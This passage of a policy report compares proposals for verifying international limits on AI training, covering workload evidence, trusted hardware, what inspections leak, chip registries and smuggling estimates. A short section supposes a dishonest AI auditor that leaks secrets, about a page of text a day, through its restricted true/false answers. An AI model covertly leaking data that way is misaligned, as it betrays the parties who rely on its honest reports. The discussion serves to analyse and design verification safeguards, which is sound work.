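Compute totals would reveal little about any of these. A model with unreadable reasoning, for example, may need just as much computation as one with readable reasoning. Cankaya therefore wants to identify each forward pass by its input and output tokens. Two slightly different models can produce the same tokens, so the prover might also have to record a hash of the values inside the model as it ran. Inspectors could then search the records for violations of almost any rule, including one the parties adopted later. Cankaya asks readers whether this is too ambitious.

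Inspectors would need much less detail under Scher and colleagues' draft, because it bans most of the activities that Cankaya's inspectors would have to tell apart. If every large group of chips is in a known place and none may carry out a large training run, inspectors can settle most questions from location and scale. They must still distinguish training from the permitted use of existing models.

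The draft's commentary compares this with the 1987 missile treaty, under which inspectors outside former missile factories could weigh and scan departing vehicles but not enter the sites. Monitoring a data centre's power, heat and network traffic from its perimeter would similarly give some clues, but Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would probably require cameras, on-chip mechanisms or inspectors inside. The draft can do without evidence about each of a model's answers only while inference is fairly safe.

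Baker and colleagues want to identify the models, data and code in large-scale use, because many different rules can be written as tests on these. They describe even a halt as such a test, since more training would create a new model with a suspicious history and more deployment would create new outputs from a forbidden model. Workload classification uses readings such as power draw to tell training from inference. They consider it too coarse to answer any of their four questions in full.

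But they do not require a complete record. They cover a rule about 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but may not cover a rule about all of it, because someone could break that rule with very little computation.

Much of this disagreement arises because the three address different rules. It is still unclear whether coarse readings can distinguish training from inference when the prover tries to make them look alike. Much of reinforcement learning is itself inference, because the model generates its own training data. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector judged from power, memory use, clock speed and temperature whether chips were training a model or running one. That is encouraging for the halt designs, but a prover who knows which readings the inspector uses can try to make training look like inference.

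### A tenth of a declared data centre

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, and its owner declares that all of them serve an approved model, but 1,000 are training another model. At 40 per cent of full speed, these 1,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The training run passes 10^22 FLOP in about seven hours, 10^24 in 29 days and 10^25 in 289 days.

The verifier could pose as a customer and question the public product, but this would not reveal the run. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss everything a company does not offer to the public.

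| Design | What the verifier would see | When | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | The declared chips, in the declared place, hard at work | At each visit | Almost total, unless an employee or a document reveals the run |
| Shavit | A record of weights that do not belong to the approved model | At the next round of inspections | The owner may claim that the work was exempt or present a forged transcript |
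| FlexHEG studies | A receipt for training, or capacity without receipts | When the devices report; at the start, if their rules block the run | Whether someone has defeated the enclosures |
| RAND, on-chip | A certificate for training, or a gap in the count | When the verifier checks the certificates | Whether the chip has a security flaw |
| RAND, network taps | Traffic between servers that inference does not explain | When analysts compare the traffic with the declaration | Nobody can yet prove from traffic that only declared work ran |
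| RAND, power sensors | Readings within the margin of error | Possibly never | The whole run |
| RAND, personnel | Testimony or intercepted messages | Whenever someone talks | How loyal the team is |
| Oxford Martin | Records that contradict the declaration or the commitments | When the neutral data centre tests them, perhaps after the run | Whether that centre is secure and the perimeter has no gaps |
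| Cankaya | Traffic that no declared request explains | When a random check selects it | A run inside one monitored group sends out very little |
| MIRI's catalogue and draft | Unusual traffic or power use, or training that slow links make impractical | During continuous monitoring | Small runs inside one group; under the draft, unresolved doubt means switching off |
| Plans with higher limits | What inspectors, hardware limits or proof of training reveal, depending on the plan | At an inspection or when the developer seeks a licence | The two licensing plans require no training licence before day 289 |

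Under Shavit's design, inspecting the records of only 24 randomly chosen chips from this site would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting this run after 30 days. At the snapshot rate in the earlier example, each chip has a 9.5 per cent chance of exposing the run by then.

The hidden run uses 4 per cent of the computation the whole site could perform at full speed. That is less than the 5.9 per cent that Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out even in their best case, so power sensors might not detect the run if those results apply to H100s. Re-executing the declared requests would not reveal it either if those requests were genuine.

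The run may also be too small for the RAND design. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features and network taps might still verify some rules on small-scale use, because these can reveal the code and data directly, but they do not expect the same of analog sensors or personnel. At a site with 100,000 chips, a run using a tenth of them would use 10,000, well within the design's scope, but the percentages in the power record would be the same.

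Cankaya's taps work best if the training needs several monitored groups, because the groups would have to exchange large amounts of data through the taps and no customer's request would explain it. If the owner kept a smaller run inside one group, only the training data and the finished weights might need to cross the boundary. If one record in 10,000 falsely described this traffic, the verifier would need about 30,000 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such record, compared with 29 if a tenth of the records were false. A power meter on each group could narrow the search by showing which groups were busy while the owner reported few customers.

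Slow links between groups of 128 chips, the example in MIRI's catalogue, would make the 1,000-chip run impractical. But a single group could pass 10^22 FLOP in just over two days and 10^24 in 226 days, so inspectors would still need evidence of what happens inside each group. If they can't get that evidence, the draft agreement requires the chips to shut down, whereas the other designs would usually leave them running during an investigation.

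### Which rules need which facts

The owner in this example could prove that the approved model produced every answer its customers received, and would need evidence about only those answers to do so. To show that nobody trained another model, the owner has to account for all the chips. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip or simplify some of their four questions when a rule requires only a positive claim about what someone did.

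A register of data centres requires only chip location, but a limit on training also requires compute totals and enough evidence about workloads to tell training from inference. If developers can divide a training run among many jobs or sites, the verifier also needs model identity to recognise which jobs trained the same model and add up their FLOP.

Like safety tests, an agreement to share a particular model with other countries depends on model identity from the start, because those countries need to know that the promised model produced the answers they receive. A promise to share a developer's *best* model is much harder to verify. Baker and colleagues specify that the shared model must outperform the developer's other models, so the verifier has to rule out a better one that the developer has kept secret.

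Verifying a ban on certain uses requires examining the content of individual forward passes and judging their purpose, because the model itself may be permitted.

### What finer evidence costs

A chip register needs inspectors and records but little new equipment. If the parties accept large errors in power measurements, they could install one sensor per server rack. Keeping errors small may require a device for every chip, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. Collecting evidence about each forward pass requires taps, storage and a secure place to rerun the computation.

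More detailed evidence also puts more secrets at risk. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of chip ownership less sensitive than declarations of chip use, because declarations of use contain weights and algorithms that a competitor could exploit directly. Cankaya prefers tokens as evidence because they are the most meaningful part of the data, but this also makes them revealing about customers. The verifier would receive only hashes, but the prover would have to keep the underlying conversations available for as long as the verifier might ask about them.

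Rivals have accepted detailed disclosure before. Under the 1991 START treaty, Washington and Moscow shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and had to provide any equipment needed to play it back. But AI records would cover far more of a country's economy. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access, though they admit that different treatment could look unfair.

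### What would settle the dispute

The evidence governments need depends mainly on the rule they want to verify. If they agree to stop large training runs, they do not need a record of every forward pass at most sites, as long as existing models remain safe to use. They cannot rely on chip location and compute totals to verify rules about which models are approved or which uses are forbidden.

They would also have to decide how much cheating matters. Cankaya asks what scale of secret activity would have serious consequences, and whether defeating a slowdown would take several secret training runs. The hidden tenth in the example would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month, but would take 79 years to reach the 10^27 FLOP at which *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* ban training. So a power meter could be good enough to enforce the higher limit even if it is useless for enforcing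 the lower one.

Experiments could answer the technical question. One team would hide training, including reinforcement learning, within declared inference, while another tried to detect it from power and traffic readings alone. If the second team usually succeeded without accusing honest operators, the halt designs could rely on coarse evidence. If it failed, even a ban on large training runs would need some of the detail that Cankaya wants.

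Cankaya's system separates recording evidence from judging it, so governments could start collecting hashes before they agree on a rule. They could choose the tests later, but they would have to install the taps before the work runs, because hashes made afterward would not be trustworthy.

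## What each design trusts, and what it lets the other side learn

A hash recorded while a workload runs is good evidence only if the verifier trusts the device that recorded it. The prover worries that the same device might send out more than the hash. The designs differ in how many components have to satisfy both sides.

### Who has to trust what

In the table, "both" means the prover and the verifier have to trust the same equipment or people. "Each its own" means each side relies only on equipment it made or chose. A single party's name means only that party depends on the item, and a dash means the design does not need it.

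| Design | Chip's designer and manufacturer | Monitoring device | Evaluation machines | Inspectors and guards | Host state's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Both: the chip makes the records | – | Both | Both | – |
| Wasil and colleagues | Verifier, if chips report their location or use | Verifier: its own satellites and sensors | – | Both | Verifier: interviews and documents |
| MIRI's catalogue | Both, in the advanced methods | Both: cameras, guarantee processors | Both | Both | Verifier: interviews, whistleblowers |
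| FlexHEG studies | – (in the strongest version) | Both: guarantee processor and enclosure | – | Both | – |
| RAND, on-chip | Both | – | Both, for some tests | Both | – |
| RAND, off-chip | – (for the most part) | Both | Verifier trusts the machines, prover controls the exits | Both | – |
| RAND, personnel | – | – | – | Both, except for spying | Verifier: somebody has to talk |
| Oxford Martin | Both, at least in the neutral data centre | Both | Both | Both | Both: the neutral operator, under supervision |
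| MIRI's draft | – (at first) | Both: cameras and sensors | Both, if inspectors re-execute work | Both | Verifier: interviews about research |
| Plans with higher limits | Both, where hardware enforces the limits | Varies | – | Both | Verifier: the host's own regulators |
| Cankaya | Each its own | Each its own, plus optical parts that both inspect | Each its own | Both | – |

The plans with higher limits leave many of these choices open, so their row is a rough reading.

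Every design needs inspectors or guards whom both sides accept. The verifier depends on them to report honestly, and the prover depends on them not to spy. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya suggests that the prover could insist on inspection teams from diverse backgrounds, whose members watch one another.

In the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier runs the machines while the prover guards the exits. The prover might build a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, and would check that nobody leaves with a storage device. Someone could still bribe a guard, but a company already takes that risk when it keeps secrets in its own data centre.

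The Oxford Martin procedure (Harack et al.) requires more shared trust than any other design, but mostly in the neutral data centre. It strictly needs confidential computing only there, so both sides have to trust the AI chips in one facility rather than millions of them.

### Whether rivals can share a chip

No known method can fully inspect an advanced AI chip without destroying it. The disagreement is about smaller devices, such as network taps and guarantee processors. Supporters of chip-based designs expect that publishing these devices' designs, vetting them jointly and inspecting them will make them acceptable to both sides.

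Laboratories can reliably photograph the circuits of a simple chip with one layer and large features. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could make monitoring devices together in an older factory, away from the trade secrets of leading manufacturers such as TSMC. In nuclear arms control, engineers developed a system called CIVET to analyse radiation readings from warheads. It ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and released only a go or no-go result.

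Cankaya also cites as a precedent TrustGuard, a small device that re-executes a processor's arithmetic and releases results only if they match. The prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that engineers might prove mathematically that it works as specified. Published designs also attract more testing. One hardware security laboratory does 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source systems, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed.

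A chip simple enough to inspect is slow, but a network tap has to keep up with a data centre's traffic. Harack and colleagues leave open whether both sides could trust any network hardware that is fast enough. They also warn that even fairly unsophisticated attackers might succeed against such a simple chip.

Baker and colleagues treat the problem as research still to be done and break it into parts. A verifier that distrusts both the designer and the factory has to check that the manufactured chip matches the published design and that the design contains no back door. Technicians would take a random sample of chips apart layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so they might save time by stripping many copies to different depths and scanning them in parallel. They could also search only the module that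 holds the secret keys, provided they confirm that it is not a decoy and that the rest of the chip uses it. The RAND paper describes these steps as technically ambitious if the verifier wants strong assurance quickly and at a reasonable price.

Dismantling a sample of devices protects against some dangers but not others, as Harack and colleagues point out. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 taps and technicians take 30 apart. If someone has altered 1,000 of the taps, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 per cent. If someone has altered only one, the chance is 0.3 per cent. A prover that wanted to falsify the records of a large training run might have to alter many devices, so the sample gives the verifier real protection. But a single spying device in the right place could expose the prover's model, and the sample would almost certainly miss it.

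The record of commercial security hardware is another reason for caution. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module they obtained. In 2025, researchers also published successful attacks on commercial confidential-computing hardware. Companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for reports of even critical flaws, and a hostile government could easily pay more. The iPhone's record is more encouraging. People often got past its secure boot in the early to mid-2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update. However, public methods are a poor guide to what an intelligence agency can do.

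Cankaya thinks shared processors are unlikely to work, given the arms control record and the possibility of invisible sabotage, and cites a review that found no accepted method of proving an electronic system free of vulnerabilities. However, Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that dismantling selected parts of a chip may reveal a different kind of sabotage, which uses hidden analog circuits.

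Cankaya proposes that each country trust only its own chips, which is also difficult. The United States would struggle to do this because American companies have most of their advanced chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. Many smaller countries could not do it and would have to borrow an ally's machines. Even the part of a network tap that turns light into digital data contains a complicated signal processor. Cankaya acknowledges that making such processors trustworthy to just one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure.

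Cankaya's design requires less work on chips but more on physical security. Several practical questions remain open, including how to install and power the taps securely, and how two devices that disagree could raise an alarm that neither side can suppress or use to smuggle out data.

The two camps are closer than they first appear, because Harack and colleagues consider something similar to Cankaya's approach. They ask whether two or more independently designed network devices could make the same commitments if no single device can satisfy both sides. An alarm would go off if the results differed.

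On present evidence, Cankaya is probably right about anything as complex as an AI chip. The argument is weaker for a slow device with a few thousand lines of logic, which rivals may well learn to vet together. Most devices an agreement would need fall between these two, because they must handle complicated traffic at full speed. A government that had to act in the next few years would be safer relying on separate devices. Research on shared ones is still worthwhile, since guarding every site may prove too expensive or too intrusive.

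### What leaves the data centre

Even equipment that works perfectly gives the other side some information. How much depends on the design.

| Design | What leaves | What else the other side could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Inspectors' observations, interview answers, satellite images | The site's layout, and any code or documents the inspectors read |
| Shavit | Hashes of weights, the result of re-execution | Who owns how many chips, or the full training transcript if someone breaks into the shared cluster |
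| FlexHEG studies | Signed statements, for instance that a run stayed below a limit | How often the developer trains models |
| RAND, technical layers | Certificates, or a result as short as pass or fail | Weights and data, if a tap or an evaluation machine leaks |
| RAND, personnel | Testimony | Trade secrets, if a witness strays from the agreed questions |
| Oxford Martin | Hash commitments, encrypted records, a result | The full records, if someone breaks into the neutral data centre |
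| Cankaya | Hashes and a short result | Perhaps the volume of traffic, and a few bits through deliberate faults |
| MIRI's catalogue and draft | Chip counts, locations, sensor readings, inspectors' observations | Under the draft, the code and data of medium-sized training runs |
| Plans with higher limits | Registries and licence applications | Developers' plans for future models |

MIRI's draft deliberately exposes the most, because American and Chinese inspectors would examine a developer's methods before approving a medium-sized run. At the other extreme, Cankaya would not let the prover's records leave the site, even in encrypted form. Harack and colleagues would send encrypted records to the neutral data centre, but a thief could copy them on the way and wait for a chance to steal the keys. However, Cankaya's preferred arrangement needs a closely guarded evaluation room at every site,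 not just one.

Crude measurements can also reveal sensitive information. Harack and colleagues cite research showing that measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can leak secret data even when confidential computing is on. Averaging over longer periods avoids this danger but makes it harder for the verifier to tell workloads apart.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

A verifier needs information to judge compliance, but the same information may help it attack the prover or compete with it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and name three things that determine how severe it is.

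Governments may resist verification because it could reveal sensitive information. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the organisation protecting his regime and give foreign governments information they could use against him. AI chips could raise similar fears if armies come to depend on them, since an enemy might use a list of their locations to choose targets. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the facilities without seeing the equipment.

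The trade-off also depends on how much irrelevant information comes with the evidence. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, in part because inspectors would have had to learn a great deal about civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets.

Finally, how much an inspection gives away depends on what the verifier can find out without permission. If the verifier already knows, from satellites and spies, everything that an inspection would accidentally reveal, the prover loses no more secrets by allowing it.

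An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that these problems feed on one another in AI, so that solving one can make another worse. It begins with the early 1963 negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. No technical measurement could settle the right number, because each inspection gave assurance but also a chance to spy. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

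The article applies this to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask about chip numbers, connections, network traffic and the workload. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. If the parties restrict what the monitor sees, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand more access.

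Better AI makes forbidden runs easier to spot, but the same software can also draw conclusions from compliance data that looks harmless. A series of summary reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A prover also has to consider what future software might find in data it hands over today.

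### How far private computation solves the problem

A sealed evaluation can examine the prover's records and release only the answer that both sides agreed on, so the verifier never has to see the data. Harack and colleagues argue that a mechanism which shows only compliance might face no trade-off. The War on the Rocks article calls the matching requirement "filterability", the ability to separate the compliance answer from the secrets around it in a way that the inspected party can check. The article accepts this as the right goal but calls it conjecture that anyone can achieve it against a hostile state.

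Restricting an auditor's answers protects large secrets better than small ones. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer can carry two bits. If a dishonest auditor could choose its answers freely in 10,000 checks a day, it could leak 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes. Leaking a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about a million years. But 2,500 bytes is about a page of text, enough for a password or a summary of a valuable training method. The prover would therefore have to recompute the answers itself, as Cankaya's cross-checks allow, or permit far fewer of them.

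Honest answers can also leak information. Suppose a verifier may ask whether a training run used more than a given number of FLOP, choosing a new number each time. If it initially knows only that the run used between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, it can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale with each question. After ten questions, it knows the size to within 0.7 per cent. Harack and colleagues see a similar danger in comparing the prover's declarations about its electricity grid with the verifier's own intelligence. The verifier could choose its data so that the answers reveal where the largest users are, and the prover could learn how much the verifier's spies know.

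The parties can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance and limiting how often anyone may ask them. But a verifier with a new suspicion then has to negotiate to add a question, as the War on the Rocks article describes.

Secret tests raise a similar problem, because the prover has to worry that they will extract other information too. Baker and colleagues suggest restricting the test program, for instance by letting it run a model but not read individual weights. That limits what a malicious verifier can steal, but it could also keep an honest verifier from finding evidence hidden in the weights.

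Cryptographic designs also reveal some information. Most zero-knowledge systems for AI hide a model's weights but require the developer to publish its architecture (the number of layers and how they fit together), which some developers consider a trade secret. Cankaya describes a newer method, so far only for image-recognition networks, that hides the architecture and reveals only the model's approximate size.

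Sealing a computation also doesn't stop inspectors and guards from learning the layout of a building, noticing when new equipment arrives and remembering it afterwards. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine secret source code in tightly controlled rooms, which shows that companies will accept some exposure of this kind. But those companies want to sell to those governments, and a rival in an arms race has no such incentive.

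Private computation therefore protects the contents of records well, if the machines are secure, but protects the pattern of activity around them much less. That may be good enough for commercial data centres, whose owners already reveal so much through building permits, electricity use and product launches that an agreement might add little to what a rival can work out. Better AI analysis strengthens both this point and the objection, because it also extracts more from public sources. The War on the Rocks argument is much harder to answer for military computing, where the pattern of activity may be what needs to stay secret.

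### What would change minds

A blind contest could test the case for shared hardware. One team would secretly alter some of the monitoring devices in a batch, and another would try to find the changes. The second team would have the published design and could destroy a sample of the devices. The contest would start with very simple devices and move up to ones fast enough for a data centre. If the second team failed even with the simple devices, supporters of joint vetting would have a weak case. Cankaya's advice to stop pursuing shared processors would look premature if the team still found the changes in the fastest devices without rejecting unaltered ones.

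Testing Cankaya's alternative requires a different kind of attack, aimed at people and buildings as well as circuits. The attackers should be able to rehearse on a copy of the equipment, as a state would, and to recruit a guard or a technician. The important results are how many bits they get in or out before anyone notices, and whether a site can stay secure for years at a price its owner would pay.

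An experiment could also test the dispute over secrecy. Two groups of intelligence analysts would study the same AI company for a year. Both would have satellite images and all public information, but only one would receive the hashes, signed statements and verdicts that an agreement would release. If the group with the compliance data learned little more about the company's plans, the War on the Rocks argument would be much weaker for civilian sites. If that group could predict the next model's size and release date, negotiators would know that the agreed disclosures revealed too much. The organisers should keep the data and repeat the exercise a few years later with better software.

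## Undeclared chips: counting production and existing stocks

Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100s and secretly keeps another 10,000. Every network tap, power meter and guarantee processor at the declared sites could work perfectly and still not detect the hidden chips. Compute accounting would also miss them, because it covers only known chips. In 100 days, the hidden chips could complete the opening example's training run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

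Every design that relies on hardware needs a count of the world's AI chips, complete enough that nobody could break the agreement using only uncounted chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres, few of them are likely to hold AI chips, and distributed training may let several small ones work as one. A missing chip is hard to find because it looks like other computer equipment from a distance.

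### Following new chips from the factory

Advanced AI chips depend on very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. They name SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as producers of that memory, known as high-bandwidth memory. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that fewer than 20 facilities made cutting-edge AI chips.

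Taken together, the designs suggest a procedure like this:

1. Inspectors at the chip factories and packaging plants count what each plant produces.
2. Every finished chip enters a registry under its serial number, with its owner and location.
3. Anyone who sells or moves the chip updates the registry, and inspectors check some of the shipments.
4. When the chip reaches a declared data centre, inspectors confirm that it is there. They return later to check a random sample.
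5. The chip stays in the registry until inspectors certify its destruction.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that the parties should normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system. Because there are so few plants, they consider a complete halt to production feasible as a last resort.

Inspectors could check the registry against deliveries of components. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chip needs six stacks of memory. If a packager declares one million chips but received 6.6 million stacks, it had enough memory for another 100,000 chips. Some stacks will be faulty or in storage, so inspectors would need to know the plant's normal rate of waste. Rough accounts of this kind already exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes public estimates of how much advanced processor, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. (Epoch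 AI is a research organisation that tracks computing power and other trends in AI.)

Chips are harder to follow after they leave the packaging plant. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and other distributors, so a chip may have several owners before anyone uses it. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected to the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips to China, as FDD (2026) reports. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the defendants allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits.

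An inspector who only counted boxes might accept dummy chips. Reading serial numbers is better, but a smuggler can copy a label. The inspector could instead send each chip a random number and have it sign the number with its secret key. A dummy could not do this unless someone had extracted a real chip's key.

### Location checks

Between inspections, chips could report their positions using the signal-delay method from MIRI's catalogue, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described in a 2024 study. Each millisecond of round-trip delay adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and seldom follow a straight line, so even without tampering a chip may appear much farther away than it is. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther still, but cannot make it seem nearer than it is.

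The check would work well for many export controls. If a chip sold to a company in Malaysia responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore and so cannot be in mainland China.

An agreement between two powers would often need much greater accuracy, because both would hold chips legally. To tell a declared data centre from a secret one 15 kilometres away, the verifier would have to measure differences of 0.1 milliseconds. Ordinary delays in network equipment could hide a difference that small, so inspectors would still have to visit.

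An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could install the key in another device at the declared site and move the chip elsewhere. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state.

Location checks can help keep a chip registry accurate, but someone has to compile the registry first, because the verifier cannot send messages to chips it doesn't know about. If a listed chip stops answering, its owner can claim that it has broken, though the rule on broken chips in MIRI's draft would limit this excuse.

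### The chips already sold

For chips sold before any registry exists, Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's public estimates. Epoch estimates a world total of 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

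The total is given in chips, but it matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million or fewer were in operation. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. A million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be as few as 435,000 TPUv7s, which would be easier to hide than a million H100s.

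Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies that manufacturers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, they would reach about 33 million and bring the total stock above 50 million by the end of the year.

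"Traced" here means only that chips were attributed to owners by estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers divided Nvidia's sales among large customers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending figures. The researchers did not follow chips to particular buildings, and the ownership estimates do not show which countries the chips are in.

The count also has large margins of error. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals is about twice the lower end. The data leave out smaller manufacturers and do not subtract retired chips. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected a mistake about Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole gap that Koopmanschap and Barten infer.

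They treat the million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is too low if a government helps its companies cheat, since those companies could hide chips whose owners are publicly known. If the owners of the 15.7 million failed to declare 5 per cent of them, another 785,000 H100-equivalents would be hidden. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute to five American companies, so China would have particular reason to worry about this kind of cheating.

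Manufacturers' sales records should be much more precise than estimates based on revenue. A verifier could compare the records with buyers' declarations and investigate any differences. But the records show only the first buyer, so the verifier would also need records from server makers and resellers, some of whom may have falsified theirs.

### What a million missing chips could do

A million H100-equivalents would fill 100 clusters of 10,000. The table shows how long hidden chips would take to reach the training limits in two kinds of agreement. It assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of full speed and that clusters can work together without losing efficiency.

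| Hidden H100-equivalents | Clusters of 10,000 | Time to 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit) | Time to 10^27 FLOP (limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 10 | 7 hours | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 42 minutes | 29 days |

MIRI's draft would fail if even one of the hundred clusters went undetected. The two plans with the higher limit could tolerate a few isolated clusters, but not ten or more that worked together. Nobody knows how many of the missing chips any single organisation controls, which matters because a million chips spread over thousands of small businesses would be much less dangerous than 100,000 held by one government.

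### Evidence from smuggling

American export controls are a real-world test of how well governments can track chips after a sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 466,000 physical chips, smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

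Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in indictments and press investigations. Epoch discounted false or exaggerated claims, then scaled up the result, assuming that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sells. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but the detection rate is largely a guess, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch's range for it is 10 to 80 per cent.

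The largest cases show how chips can disappear after an apparently legal sale. The Super Micro indictment concerns $2.5 billion of servers, though it explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own survey of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 might have an innocent explanation, and nobody has proved that those chips went to China. But it shows that a manufacturer can check a customer's sites and still not know where all its chips are.

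Trade records can reveal such gaps without anyone visiting a site. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, searched for individual diverted shipments and identified only 50, worth $13.4 million in total. It believes its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

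Epoch estimates that smugglers took about 480,000 H100-equivalents to China in 2025. That is nearly 4 per cent of the roughly 13 million sold worldwide that year. A registry with inspections should work better than export controls, which lack China's cooperation and don't track most chips after they are sold. Selling smuggled chips is legal within China, but an agreement that Beijing supported could change that.

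Smuggling would also make an honest declaration difficult. If Chinese officials listed only domestic production and official imports, they might omit a third of the country's computing power without meaning to deceive. They would have to persuade companies to admit to having smuggled chips, perhaps by promising that neither government would punish them. Otherwise American inspectors could mistake those chips for part of a secret state programme.

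### Chips made in China

Inspectors at TSMC would not see the AI chips that Chinese factories produce. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's main producer, would make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's output is limited mainly by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The company supplements Chinese memory with stockpiled foreign memory, slower substitutes and smuggled supplies. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch expects the shortage to ease by 2030, but Huawei's chips would still be three to four years behind Nvidia's.

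Such a small share supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view that concentrated supply makes monitoring feasible today. But if Nvidia ships 10 million H100-equivalents, 4 per cent of that is 400,000, enough for forty clusters of 10,000. An agreement with a low limit on training would have to account for that many chips. The memory stockpiles also weaken the component check described earlier, because a producer could use memory it bought before inspections began.

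To count Huawei's output, foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. China would want the same access to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore need the consent of other governments, and Taiwan would find it awkward to let Chinese officials into TSMC's most advanced plants. An international inspectorate might be easier to accept.

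### How the designs handle the count

The table compares how each design would account for chips already sold and for future production. It draws partly on Koopmanschap and Barten's coding of the proposals.

| Design | Chips already sold | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Directory of owners; accepts that old chips may carry out smaller runs | Tracking from the factory |
| Wasil and colleagues | Location registry, satellites, customs and financial data | Factory inspections |
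| MIRI's catalogue | Self-reported registry, inspections, intelligence | Tracking from factory to data centre |
| FlexHEG studies | Registration, inspection and some recalls | Guarantee processors added during manufacture |
| Baker and colleagues (RAND) | Declared clusters, with informants and intelligence to find others | Tracking, or seals fitted before the hardware leaves the factory |
| Harack and colleagues (Oxford Martin) | Location registry and inspected sites | Factory inspections and production tracking |
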